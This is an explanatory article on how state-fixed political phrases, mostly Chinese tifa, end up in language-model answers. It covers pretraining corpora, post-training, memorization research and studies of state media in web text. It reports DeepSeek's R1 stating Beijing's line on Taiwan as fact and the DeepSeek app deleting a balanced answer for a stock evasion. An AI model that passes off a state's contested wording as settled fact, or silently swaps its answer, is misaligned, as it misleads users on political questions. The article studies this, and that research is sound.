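# Official political phrases as evidence of how a language model was trained

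## The routes by which an official phrase reaches a model's answers

An official formulation (*tifa* in Chinese) is wording that a state or ruling party has fixed for a political matter and requires or expects others to repeat. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, often produce official formulations when people ask them about politics. Researchers disagree about what this shows about how a company trained its model. Most of the evidence concerns China, but the question arises wherever a state strongly influences what people write.

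Taiwan supplies a typical case. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 normally writes out a stretch of reasoning before it answers. Here it skipped the reasoning and replied: "Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times". The rest of the answer ran through the one-China principle and the leadership of the Communist Party. Both "inalienable part" and "sacred territory" stand on a list of party phrases that Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, drew up to test 17 models. (Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature, and so is a party to the dispute as well as a student of it.)

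Researchers differ on where the sentence came from. Ko takes such wording as a sign that the model trained on Chinese propaganda, or on web pages that repeated its wording. Naseh and colleagues suspect that it results from design choices DeepSeek made during training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's models, does not settle whether the cause is the training text, later fine-tuning or a filter on the finished answers. The way a company makes a model helps explain why one sentence has so many possible sources.

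### From corpus to base model

A developer starts with a corpus, a very large collection of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a later DeepSeek model, reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. No one could read that much text, so developers use rules and programs to add, remove or repeat material, which is called data curation. DeepSeek filtered out web text that machines had produced in batches or from templates. The reason was technical, since too much of this text can degrade a model. Such a filter might also remove near-identical reprints of an official news item, which would reduce how often an official phrase appears in the corpus.

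Some developers consider opinions and values when they choose training data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus whose makers chose mostly edited and moderated sources and avoided Reddit and unfiltered web crawls, hoping to reduce biased and offensive output. Developers could use the same method to promote a party line. Li Dong (李栋, 2024), in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (roughly, "Thoughts on building a Chinese-language AI corpus for the new era"), assumes that the political leaning of a model's answers depends mainly on its corpus. Li, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, therefore wants the state to build corpora with the correct political direction.

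The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more probable. Training repeats this across the whole corpus. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the result is a learned distribution over continuations, not a table of canned sentences. The developer now has a base model, which continues text. Given the first half of a party newspaper's editorial, it will tend to produce a plausible second half that includes official phrases.

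### Post-training and the finished service

A base model makes a poor assistant, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to act as an assistant. The developer first fine-tunes the model on instructions paired with good responses. People then compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer, either through a separate reward signal or directly on the comparisons.

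Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published its training data. Its main pretraining text came to 4.05 terabytes, with another 180 gigabytes of more carefully filtered material added towards the end of pretraining. The example answers came to 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the main pretraining text, and the preference data to 810 megabytes. Political text was also more common in pretraining. Across the datasets in the study, about 5.4% of pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in post-training. On eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88), and most base models already expressed those positions before post-training.

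That is decent evidence that political content can come from pretraining. But it mostly concerns English text and ordinary policy disputes such as migration, and a developer can still train a model to follow a particular political line with very little data. Fine-tuning and ratings change the same weights that hold everything the model learned in pretraining, so Lin warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter on a neutral core. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the combined result of both stages.

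The deployed service around a model can add or remove phrases without changing the model's weights. The company can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message to dictate or forbid a wording. It can also use a filter to inspect questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Reporters at DW, the German broadcaster, watched DeepSeek's app write a fairly balanced answer on Taiwan's status, delete it seconds later and replace it with "Let's talk about something else". That stock line was an evasion, but a company could as easily insert an official phrase. Such interventions also happen outside China. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a political topic (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*).

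DeepSeek's hosted service is not a necessary cause of the Taiwan sentence. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) records the sentence from the hosted chatbot, in reply to the question whether Taiwan is a country, but Naseh and colleagues ran R1 on their own machines and the behaviour persisted. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. About 97.3% drew a template-like answer favourable to China, and the rest drew an outright refusal. They kept only prompts that triggered the behaviour, so the figure does not measure how often R1 does this on political questions in general. They also locate the censorship in the "base model", by which they mean the model that DeepSeek distributes. That model has been through post-training, so either pretraining or post-training could be the source.

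### Memorization and repetition

A model can retain a fixed sentence from among trillions of tokens mainly because the sentence is repeated. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a stretch of training text word for word or nearly so. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for it that others still use. A string *s* counts as extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows a *k*-token passage *p* somewhere in the training data and the model, given *p* and always choosing the most probable next token, produces *s* exactly.

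They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, and asked for 50 tokens at a time. The share of strings they could extract rose with the size of the model, the number of copies in the corpus (from 2 to about 900) and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was log-linear, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed amount to the share. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

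The same experiment used GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, as a control. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. An official formulation is a common phrase almost by definition, so a model's ability to finish one is weak evidence of which documents it was trained on.

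Later work has upheld the main result. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated finding in this literature, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reproduces the log-linear rise in memorization with both number of copies and model size. The best causal evidence comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same corpus, with and without extra passages. They assigned each passage at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. Memorization depended on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies left a weaker trace among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. By the end of training, the models had forgotten passages that appeared only in the first quarter, but they retained passages confined to the last quarter better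 than those spread throughout.

Both results bear on official phrases, if they can be extrapolated from models far smaller than DeepSeek's. In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, a phrase needs a great many copies spread throughout training, and state media are one of the few sources that could provide them. The timing result, however, suggests that a modest amount of text late in training could have a considerable effect, which would make it more likely that a developer added the text on purpose.

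Developers routinely strip exact duplicates from a corpus, but official formulations mostly recur inside articles that differ a little from one another, so this filtering leaves them in. Near-copies also reinforce each other in training. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a small model on texts containing ten versions of a 100-token passage and measured how well one could tell passages the model was trained on from passages it was not, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 when every version after the first had four tokens changed, and 0.59 with a single copy.

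A model does not always memorize text that is repeated in its training data. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used a training objective that skips selected tokens, so the model is never trained to predict a long passage without gaps. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorization of test passages that occurred up to 128 times. When a model has memorized text, post-training does not reliably remove it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the extraction of two entire novels, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial assistant that had been through post-training.

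These experiments do not fully explain the Taiwan sentence. A memorization test gives the model the opening of the text it should complete, but someone who asks whether Taiwan is a country does not supply the opening of the official sentence. Memorization explains how the model can produce that sentence, but not why it does so instead of repeating one of the many other things people have written about Taiwan. The official wording may dominate the relevant part of the corpus, or later training may have favoured it.

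### Stage and intention

The stage at which a phrase entered a model doesn't show whether the developer intended it, though much discussion of these phrases treats the two questions as one. A developer who followed Li's proposal would deliberately install a political line through the pretraining corpus, and a phrase can also enter by accident during post-training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, though nobody had asked for them. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and had trained the model with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the habit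 spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers were included in the example data for later training. OpenAI eventually withdrew the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For a model already in training, it relied on an instruction in the prompt instead.

Human ratings can have a similar effect. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after post-training continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The word "nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words before post-training to 51.4 after. Juzek and Ward then asked volunteers to choose between pairs of abstracts, and the volunteers chose the version with more such words only 52.4% of the time. They were not Meta's raters, so the link to Llama's training is only plausible. Still, the result suggests that a slight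 preference might be enough to make a word more common. Raters who find an official phrase more familiar or safer could lead a model to use it more, without any instruction from the company.

| Stage | The developer meant it | The developer did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The company builds its corpus around politically approved text, as Li recommends | State news text fills the web and enters the corpus with everything else |
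| Post-training | The company writes example answers that use the official wording | Ratings or rewards happen to favour a phrase, as they favoured OpenAI's goblins |
| Deployed service | A system prompt or filter imposes the wording | A system prompt written for another purpose brings the wording out |

The route in the top right cell works without any company's cooperation. Waight and colleagues argue that state-coordinated media reach American developers' training data this way. State-coordinated media are news texts that a state has scripted or selected for distribution, whichever outlet prints them.

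Intention also comes in degrees. A company may know that its web crawl is full of state media and decide that removing it is not worth the effort, and a company under Chinese rules on political content has a reason to leave it in. Neither company sought the phrase, but both bear some responsibility for it. The table also shows that the training stage at which a phrase first appears does not establish whether the company intended it, since a phrase that appears only after post-training may be an accident and one already in the base model may be there by design.

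That leaves four possible answers to where the Taiwan sentence came from. It may be a corpus echo, which the model produces because the wording was frequent in the pretraining corpus, though the developer did not seek it. It may be an installed formulation, which the developer trained the model to produce, either through the choice of corpus or through example answers and rewards. It may be an inherited formulation, which the model took over from another model because the developer built on that model's weights or trained on its outputs. The fourth answer is that the wording alone may not be enough to identify the source, since all three can look identical.

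## How states fix, spread and replace official formulations

The Taiwan sentence can be evidence about a model only because the Chinese state settled its wording long before any language model existed. Someone who agrees that Taiwan belongs to China could say so in hundreds of ways, so a speaker who uses both "inalienable part" and "sacred territory" in one sentence has almost certainly picked the phrases up somewhere, perhaps through several intermediaries. How much one can infer from these phrases depends on how strictly the state controls them, how widely it spreads them and how often it changes them.

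### Why the exact words matter

The standard work on the Chinese case is Michael Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics*, a 1992 book of five studies. Schoenhals described the regulation of language in China as "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" (quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*). Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard's 1994 review of the book draws out its less obvious argument that the phrases owe more to the officials who draft and circulate party documents than to anyone's ideological convictions. In the 1950s one of those officials, Hu Qiaomu, went through the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, at breakfast while a junior editor took down his remarks. In 1978 the party republished his remarks from 1955 as guidelines for newspaper work.

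This system requires people to repeat a formulation word for word. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Howard Wang (2025) traces this rule to the party's belief that Marxism gives it a scientific method. The party therefore regards its formulations as accurate findings and a paraphrase as an error. The *People's Daily* wrote in 1978 that "a minute difference in tifa is a massive difference in theory".

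In one of Wang's examples, the Central Committee, the party's leading body between congresses, wrote to every party committee, ministry and newspaper in 1953, telling them to replace the slogan "technology leans to one side" with "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". Both phrases appear to recommend Soviet technology, but the Committee objected to the wording of the first.

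In 2019 a department head at the Central Party School, Zhang Zhiming, explained why it was wrong to say that the party had "transformed from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Two former party leaders, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had used that wording. The approved version is more than thirty words long in English, and Zhang said nobody should shorten it. Wang, following the political scientist Holly Snape, takes the correction as a sign of a real policy change, since the party now wanted to be both revolutionary and ruling.

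This strictness makes the phrases useful to someone examining a model. Nobody would produce the approved thirty words by chance, so a full reproduction is much better evidence of a model's sources than the short version, "from revolutionary party to ruling party", which many writers might arrive at independently.

Official wording can also change too little to be useful for dating a text. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak described the "authoritative discourse" of the late Soviet Union. After Stalin's death, nobody had the standing to correct the party's language from outside it, so the people who wrote speeches and editorials copied earlier ones to be safe. Long passages became standard and were reused from text to text, and people performed them at meetings with little attention to their literal meaning. A phrase from such a system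 is easy to recognise but hard to date, because it stays much the same for twenty years. The Chinese party still edits its phrases, and each edit helps to date the texts that use the new wording.

It isn't always clear which phrases count as official formulations. Li Chi, who began the English-language study of these phrases in the 1950s, wrote that they stood out in prose "like the hard and dark knots of the bark of a tree". Perry Link, whose *An Anatomy of Chinese* (2013) Wang draws on, likewise treats official speech as a variety of Chinese with its own vocabulary and grammar. But the party, which regularly publishes lists of new formulations, has never published a definition of one. Wang identifies them by four marks. A formulation expresses a political judgement that party media repeat verbatim, its authority comes from the party's leaders, and it has a place in party documents. Often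 it also joins two aims that seem to conflict, such as growth and security. A slogan does not qualify just by becoming popular. Wang admits that identifying formulations is more of an art than a science, so any list compiled for testing models depends partly on the compiler's judgement.

### The life of one formulation

Party leaders argue about wording in private, through a system of internal documents and newsletters called *neibu*. The open press publishes the result. In 1986 a party group working on political reform agreed on what it wanted and then spent two days choosing a phrase to sum it up. It settled on "building a socialist democracy", which went into the next Party Congress report.

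Wang traces a more recent phrase, the "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), from trial versions to the front page. The phrase had to displace an older priority, set out in 2002 when Jiang Zemin said that development "must be the party's top priority". Every Party Congress report since then has included some version of that line. In April 2014 Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012, gave a speech setting out a broader idea of national security. In that speech and two more that year, he tried several wordings that gave security the same weight as development. One called for "equal emphasis on development and security", and another for an integrated approach to "the two major issues".

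None of the trial wordings spread widely in party propaganda, and the party's main documents of 2015 and 2016, including the five-year plan, still put development first. Wang interprets this as quiet resistance from other leaders. Then, in October 2020, a Central Committee meeting endorsed the integrated approach. Xi lectured the Politburo on it in December, and the next five-year plan adopted it.

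Wang counted how often the final wording appeared in a large database of Chinese newspapers. From 2002 to 2016 it appeared twice, once in 2009 and once in 2014. It then appeared 47 times in 2017, 54 times in 2018, 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021, about forty times the 2019 figure. These counts leave out the trial versions, so they understate how much people were discussing the idea before 2020, but they show how suddenly a rare wording can become common once the party has adopted it.

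This formulation has no single starting date. It first appeared in print in 2009, the leader raised the idea in 2014, and it was adopted in 2020. The adoption date probably matters most for a language model, since a single article from 2009 would hardly affect what it learns.

On a visit to Shanghai in November 2019, Xi described China's system as a "whole-process" democracy, but the settled form, "whole-process people's democracy", came only in 2021. Wording can also start with lower-level officials. According to The China Story's *The Language of Discipline*, provincial leaders were already pledging in January 2016 to safeguard Xi "as the core", but it became clear only in October that the new expressions were official formulations.

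### How a phrase spreads

Once the leaders have settled on a phrase, the party explains it to its own members. Wang cites a 1983 internal publication that listed and explained the new formulations from the latest Party Congress, and says a local party office copied the list for propaganda departments. The *People's Daily* explains new formulations to the public after major meetings. Xinhua, the state news agency, often runs similar explanations, and the two outlets reprint each other's reports.

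Officials then repeat the phrase to show where they stand, a practice called *biaotai*. Since the party does not recognise a loyal opposition, an official who fails to repeat a leader's phrase may appear to be resisting it. One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report to superiors was no good if it left out the projects they had ordered, however much other work it described. Party leaders know that this produces empty repetition. Xi has complained that "learning cannot just stop at memorizing some concepts and tifa", and an official of the *People's Daily* has called on party members to "oppose 'false loyalty'".

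These practices produce a lot of text that its writers may not have believed. A corpus does not record whether a writer was sincere, and a model learns as much from a report written out of duty as from a sincere one.

Newspapers also copy official text more directly. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured what they call scripted propaganda, in which newspapers are forced to reprint lightly adapted articles that the government has written. (Hannah Waight also led the 2026 study of state media and language models.) These articles were hard to distinguish from ordinary agency copy, which newspapers everywhere reprint by choice. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), describes their method.

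The researchers examined more than 11 million articles from 46 party and commercial newspapers, published between 2012 and 2022. They looked for groups of near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least ten of the papers. Weather reports, football results and other routine agency material rarely formed groups that large. As a check, the researchers compared the groups with over 1,000 leaked propaganda directives collected by the website China Digital Times. The leaks cannot cover every order, so the method may count articles that papers reprinted willingly as ordered ones. It also misses any script that went to fewer than ten of the papers. Still, the leaked orders make this much better evidence than similarity alone.

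By this measure, scripted articles rose from 6.1% of the content of party newspapers in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. The increase was much larger on the front page, from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021, and papers increasingly printed the scripts verbatim. On politically sensitive days, such as during the annual parliamentary session, scripts made up more than half of all articles in party papers. Scripts also reached the open web, where they made up about a tenth of the headline stories on the homepage of Sina, a popular commercial news site, between 2012 and 2019.

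Scripts are much more common than the 7.8% average in the subjects on which people test language models. They made up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy, 22.0% of those on nationalism and values, and 19.9% of those on national politics, against 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood. Scripts can also dominate coverage at particular times. In a separate set of 708 newspapers, fewer than 50 articles a day mentioned the new coronavirus in the weeks before coverage surged on 21 January 2020, and nearly all of those were scripted. Chinese newspaper text on the virus from those weeks contains little besides the government's account. State text can therefore dominate what a model learns about one subject even if it is a tiny part of the whole corpus.

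Scripts often contain official formulations, but the two are different. One script from May 2012 was a factual report on heavy rain and the response to it, and a newspaper can use an official formulation in an article written by its own staff. Counts of scripted articles therefore measure only one channel through which formulations spread. They miss the speeches, local reports and study materials in which officials repeat the phrases of their own accord.

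### Replacement and translation

The party also withdraws phrases. Until 2013 it said that markets played a "fundamental role" in allocating resources, and after that year's reforms it changed this to "decisive role". Party outlets explained why the new adjective was more accurate. The party condemns phrases outright less often, but its leaders now call the Cultural Revolution slogan "taking class struggle as the key link" an "erroneous tifa".

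Such replacements help an investigator because ordinary language seldom changes on a known day for a known reason. A model that still produces "fundamental role" presumably learned it from text written before the change, or from later text that discusses the old line. A developer who trained a model to follow current policy would have no reason to teach it a retired phrase. But retired phrases survive in old newspapers and web pages, so a model trained on the web at large could well produce them.

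Sometimes, however, an old formulation stays in use alongside a new one. The party kept "development first" after it adopted the integrated approach. Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress included a slightly reworded version, and party writers now call development the "first priority" and national security the "top priority". An investigator who assumed that the new phrase had replaced the old one would misdate much of the text.

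Those two labels also show that fixed wording can vary in translation. Jiang's speech of 2002 and Xi's report of 2022 use the same Chinese term for development's status, 第一要务. Wang, a careful translator, renders it as "top priority" in the first and "first priority" in the second. An investigator can search Chinese text for the four characters, but has to search English text for every reasonable translation of them. The state reduces this problem by publishing English versions of its major documents, in which the standard phrases have standard equivalents, such as "sacred territory", that few people writing natural English would come up with. An answer that matches the official English word for word therefore suggests that the model was trained on official English text, or on writers who quote it. A looser rendering might be the model's own translation of something it learned in Chinese.

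### Inferring decisions from wording

People inferred hidden decisions from official wording long before language models existed. During the Second World War, analysts at the US Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service listened to German radio and tried to work out what Germany's leaders knew and intended. One of the analysts, Alexander George, later checked their conclusions in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

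The analysts started from the content of a broadcast and used their knowledge of past broadcasts to infer what the propagandists were trying to achieve. From that goal they inferred the policy, expectation or military situation that would explain it. They had tried elaborate schemes for coding and counting words, but abandoned them as too cumbersome to use on a deadline.

George compared their inferences with captured German documents, in particular the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal CIA memo, reports that 81% of the inferences were accurate. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis*, a review of the book, notes that this figure covers only the inferences George was able to score. It also suggests that the Americans did less well than their British counterparts on Germany's V-weapons. George was assessing the work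 of his own former section, and the memo reports no known comparable published study of the analysts who covered other countries.

The memo's simplest examples of the method are Chinese. In 1971 China's Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. No retaliation had followed the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect none this time. But in December 1978, Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats last recorded in the files before the 1962 war with India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. The past use of the words, which the memo calls their context, showed which warning was more serious. Without the files, a reader would have found "serious warning" the more alarming of the two.

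*Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of this work, reports another success. On 1 November 1950, shortly after Chinese forces entered the Korean War, analysts estimated from an unusual propaganda campaign that China had sent 100,000 or more troops. Other intelligence offices were reporting 18,000. However, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence wanted the analysts to report only the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusion beyond that "dangerous". Some of the other successes Terrazas lists are less persuasive, because they are events the method would have predicted if anyone had applied it at the time.

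Wang's case study has the same weakness. The resistance to Xi's proposal became visible only after it ended, when the phrase's sudden repetition in 2020 showed that such repetition had been missing since 2014. An analyst in 2014 could not have distinguished a blocked phrase from one that was slow to catch on.

The wartime method assumed that one leadership controlled the media and used them on purpose. The CIA memo's author was already worried in 1988 that this assumption was failing in the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev had allowed newspapers to disagree. The assumption does not hold for language models. An analyst who finds "sacred territory" in the *People's Daily* knows who decided to put it there. If the same words turn up in an answer from DeepSeek's R1, the decision may have been the party's, DeepSeek's or both.

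The other difference is that George could check his inferences against the diaries of the man who ran the propaganda. Researchers who infer a company's training methods from its model's phrases seldom have comparable records, and without them nobody can put an accuracy figure like 81% on their work. The nearest substitute is an open model whose makers have published its training data.

### Official phrases in ordinary speech

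Official phrases are weakest as evidence where they have passed into everyday use. In an op-ed excerpted in The China Story's *Fitting Words*, the novelist Yan Lianke wrote that China has two conflicting languages, the state's and ordinary people's, but he complained in the same passage that official language was "creeping into the lives of ordinary people". Qing Cao, introducing a volume on language and social change in China, goes further, arguing that people have largely come to depend on regulated language to make sense of their world.

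China Heritage's *Watching China Watching (III)* describes the result as a mixture of party language, slang, bureaucratic jargon and advertising. People also use official words in ways that contradict their official meaning. "Serve the People" hangs at the entrances of party and government offices throughout China, but according to China Heritage's *New China Newspeak 新华文体*, most people understand it to mean "Keep Out!".

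A phrase in a corpus may therefore come from a loyal official, a sarcastic blogger, a foreign scholar or a Taiwanese newspaper quoting Beijing in order to disagree. A model trained on all of them would learn the phrase and something about the context in which each writer used it. So an investigator should record whether the model presents a phrase as fact, as R1 did with the Taiwan sentence, or attributes it to the Chinese government.

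Brødsgaard raised a related objection to Schoenhals in 1994, pointing out that dissidents and underground publishers used a different language. This objection still stands, and it applies more strongly to a web corpus, which includes Chinese text from Taiwan and the diaspora. Brødsgaard also expected the growth of commercial media to make the old system harder to maintain. The opposite has happened, at least in the press. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* reports that scripted articles are very common in commercial newspapers too.

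Short and general phrases are the least useful. "Peace and development" has been part of a major formulation since the Deng era, but the words would suit almost any speech at the United Nations. Counting such general words can mislead. Many analysts of Chinese politics inferred that security had become more important when the word "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang objects that the word is not a formulation, and that a term's frequency within one document does not show its weight. A party newspaper had criticised the same practice in 2012. Counting politically flavoured words in a chatbot's answers can also mislead for these reasons.

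### Mandated wording outside China

The definition of an official formulation also covers wording prescribed by governments other than China's. Russia's government provides the clearest recent example. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government called the invasion a "special military operation". The media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told outlets to rely on official Russian sources and threatened to block any outlet that wrote about an attack, an invasion or a declaration of war. In March a new law made spreading "false information" about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

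This fits the definition, since the state fixed the wording and expected others to repeat it. But the Russian government enforced the phrase mainly by punishing the alternatives, and it has been less consistent than the Chinese party. Vladimir Putin himself spoke of a "war" in December 2022. Russian journalists in exile never stopped using the word, so Russian text on the web contains both terms, and a writer's choice between them often reveals a political position. That makes the pair a good test of what a model has learned, and a more revealing one than a single phrase with no alternative in current use.

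On 20 January 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Federal agencies had to adopt the new name. Private citizens and newspapers did not, but in February the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept using "Gulf of Mexico". Google changed the name on its maps for users in the United States, kept "Gulf of Mexico" for users in Mexico and showed both names elsewhere.

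Within the federal government, "Gulf of America" is plainly an official formulation, because it was introduced on an exact date and its use is required. Outside the government it is a borderline case, since the state expected others to use the phrase and put pressure on at least one organisation that would not. The United States being a democracy is no reason to exclude it, because the definition concerns what a state does with words, not how its government came to power. The resulting text does differ, however, because American newspapers were free to reject the name and argue about it, and many articles from 2025 contain both names in a single sentence that explains the dispute. If a model trained on those articles used only "Gulf of America", without comment, its training text would be a poor explanation, and it would be worth examining what the developer did afterwards.

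## The view that the phrases are echoes of the training corpus

On this view, a language model repeats official phrases because the web is full of them, and its developer need not have encouraged them. Waight and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, argue that public debate has concentrated on who owns and regulates a model and has overlooked governments' power over the text from which every model learns. A state that scripts its newspapers, keeps them free to read and censors their critics will supply much of what a web crawler finds about its politics, and American companies then train on that text. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

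Three of their six studies concern the training text. In one they looked for state-coordinated media in an open corpus, in another they tested whether commercial models could complete phrases from that media, and in the third they trained a model on it.

### State text in an open corpus

Companies rarely disclose their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text cleaned for training language models. They compared the 189 million documents in its Chinese portion with about 423,000 newspaper articles that the earlier study of scripted propaganda had identified, and with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

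Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers used software to split each document into words and list every run of five. They then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of documents, which is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), where *a* and *b* list how often each five-word run occurs in the two documents. The similarity is 0 if the documents share no run and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions.

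The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match, a threshold they chose after two assistants read a sample of pairs. Of the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% were copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% were.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly this rate, but for documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. It was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee, partly because of the search terms. A document counted as about a plenum only if it contained the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and few people outside official reporting use all three together.

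The paper compares the 1.64% with Chinese Wikipedia, whose own pages make up 0.04% of the corpus, about one forty-first as much. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. A search for copied Wikipedia text by the same method found it in 0.13% of documents, which still makes state text about twelve times as common.

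The matches were spread across many sites. Only 12.2% came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The list of such sites is probably incomplete, so the true figure may be higher. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million. The top ten also included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels.

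Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. Waight and colleagues conclude that some of the text came from outlets that had to carry government scripts, but more of it probably came from the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet. This makes the finding more relevant to official formulations, which officials and writers repeat well beyond the scripted articles.

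The study shows that a developer who trains on ordinary Chinese web text will take in a lot of official wording without looking for it. But companies filter their data and buy or collect text from elsewhere, so the study cannot show what any particular company used.

### Completing the party's sentences

Waight and colleagues used a looser version of Carlini and colleagues' completion test to find out what text commercial models had been trained on. They needed phrases that a model would probably have memorized if its training data contained them. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that selects the features that best predict an outcome, to choose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that marked a document as state-coordinated. They chose another 1,000 that marked ordinary Chinese web text, drawn from documents with little or no overlap with the state articles.

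The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and set it to give the most probable continuation. They compared its answer with the real ending by edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorized if the distance was below 0.4, and left out cases where the model refused to answer.

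The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary web phrases. Some of the completed phrases consist almost entirely of official formulations. For example, a model completed without error a phrase that runs through a series of party slogans, from Xi Jinping Thought to the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds".

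A threshold of 0.4 is generous for official formulations, which people are supposed to repeat exactly. One party sentence describes China's path as a new choice for countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model's version replaced "independence" with "their own unique culture", but it scored 0.37 and so still counted as memorized. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cut the memorization rates by about half.

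The researchers also wanted evidence that the models had trained on whole state articles, since stock phrases also circulate outside them. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 passages, GPT-3.5 Instruct ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one. The researchers present these cases only as proof that such memorization exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

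Some of these completions are persuasive. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Opus all supplied the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits, when given the opening of a May 2015 report on an interest rate cut. Others are much weaker. Sonnet's only success was a report on Xi's New Year address for 2018. The second half of that passage repeats a photo caption from the first half, so the model could have copied it from the prompt. Four models completed Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an aircraft fire, but these messages follow a set form, so a model that knew the form could have written most of it.

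Official phrases may simply be easy to guess. Waight and colleagues tested this by looking up each ten-word opening in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents and recording how it continued. They calculated the entropy of the endings, *H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the share of the opening's occurrences that had the ending *x*. Entropy is zero if there is only one ending and rises as the endings become more varied.

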